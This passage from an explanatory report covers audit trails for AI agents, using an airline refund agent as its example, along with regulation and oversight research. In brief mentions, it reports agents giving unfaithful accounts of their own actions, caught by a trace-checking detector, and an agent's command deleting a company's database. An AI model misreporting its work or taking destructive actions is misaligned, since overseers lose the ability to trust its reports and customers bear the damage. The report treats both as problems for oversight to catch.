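None of these duties applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the 2026 postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three articles. The logging duties therefore start when the human-oversight duties do, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system.

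A company that keeps records for only six months may delete them before a dispute ends. Moffatt's claim against Air Canada took 15 months, so a company should keep the records of any contested case until the case is over.

New US guidance for banks on model risk does not cover AI agents. Model risk is the risk of loss from models that are wrong or that people misuse. Federal regulators issued the guidance on April 17, 2026, to replace their 2011 version. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, calls it Bulletin 2026-13. *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates, but it excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving."

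Banks still need controls for agents despite the exclusion. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* quotes the guidance's next sentence, which says a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for systems the guidance doesn't cover. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must work out agentic AI for themselves. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reported that the regulators planned to ask the industry for information on the subject.

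In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI, asking organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance and keep people meaningfully accountable for what the agent does. The framework is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to keep a log.

### Private data, unread logs and unrepeatable runs

Detailed logs contain names, travel plans, complaints and sometimes card numbers, so every extra copy increases the risk that a thief will steal this information or an employee will misuse it. The airline can reduce this risk by masking card numbers, limiting who can open the logs and deleting them on schedule. But it can't remove everything personal, because an investigator may need the customer's exact words. Storage is a smaller problem for text. If each trace took one megabyte, 1,000 refunds a day would fill about 365 gigabytes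 a year, although screenshots would take far more.

A log reveals errors only if it is read, and nobody will read 1,000 traces a day, but software can do some of the reading. For example, a nightly program could check promised refunds against the payment system. For claims that are harder to match, Yang and colleagues built a detector that checks an agent's report against its trace. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. The same model found 60% when given only a one-sentence request. The same research team produced the detector's checklist and the correct labels, so part of the detector's advantage may come from matching that team's definitions.

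Investigators often can't reproduce an agent's mistake because, as Jin and colleagues point out, the same system can take a very different path on the same task. The saved trace still shows what happened the first time. To test a suspected cause, the airline could run the refund 20 times with the March rules and 20 times with the current ones. If the agent overpaid 19 times with the old rules and never with the new ones, the old rules almost certainly caused the overpayments. This test works only while the same model is available. Replaying runs also helps little when investigators don't know where to look. Among the failures that Chen and colleagues collected, replaying raised the share of correctly identified steps from 30.3% to 33.3%.

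An approval log may show that an employee clicked "approve" on a refund at 2:02 p.m., but it doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the refund. Saving the screen and the time spent on it helps somewhat. An employee who approved a page of fare rules after four seconds didn't read it, but one who took four minutes could have been reading carefully or talking on the phone. Planted errors are a better test of whether reviewers pay attention, and the effective oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act calls for depends on that attention.

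### Prevention, repair and proof of fault

An ordinary log prevents little, because the software writes it as the damage happens. PocketOS could see the command that deleted its database only after the database was gone. A record made before an action can prevent more. Jarmak describes a system that saves the intended action under a unique number before carrying it out. If the refund agent crashes before it learns whether a payment went through, its replacement finds the saved entry and tries again with the same number. The payment system recognises the number and returns the earlier result instead of paying twice.

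Audit trails are more useful for repair, as the search for refunds based on the March rules shows. But a log isn't a backup, and the most useful records may be in other systems, like the payment records and emails that helped PocketOS's customers rebuild their bookings.

A trail can also show who had control over an error. The airline's records would show that the employee didn't ignore the fare rules, since the screen never displayed them, and would point to whoever maintained the search tool. They wouldn't settle whether the airline took reasonable care, which is a legal judgement. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about its chatbot and lost. Records of careful testing might have helped its defence, but records of earlier complaints about the same answer would have hurt it.

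Evidence that audit trails reduce losses is hard to find. The studies here measure whether an investigator can name a faulty step or spot a false claim, mostly in benchmark runs where nobody lost money. They don't compare how quickly companies with full and partial records repair real damage. A company could test this on a small scale by giving two groups of engineers the same past incidents, one group with full traces and the other with only the agents' messages, and timing how long each group takes to find a fix that works.
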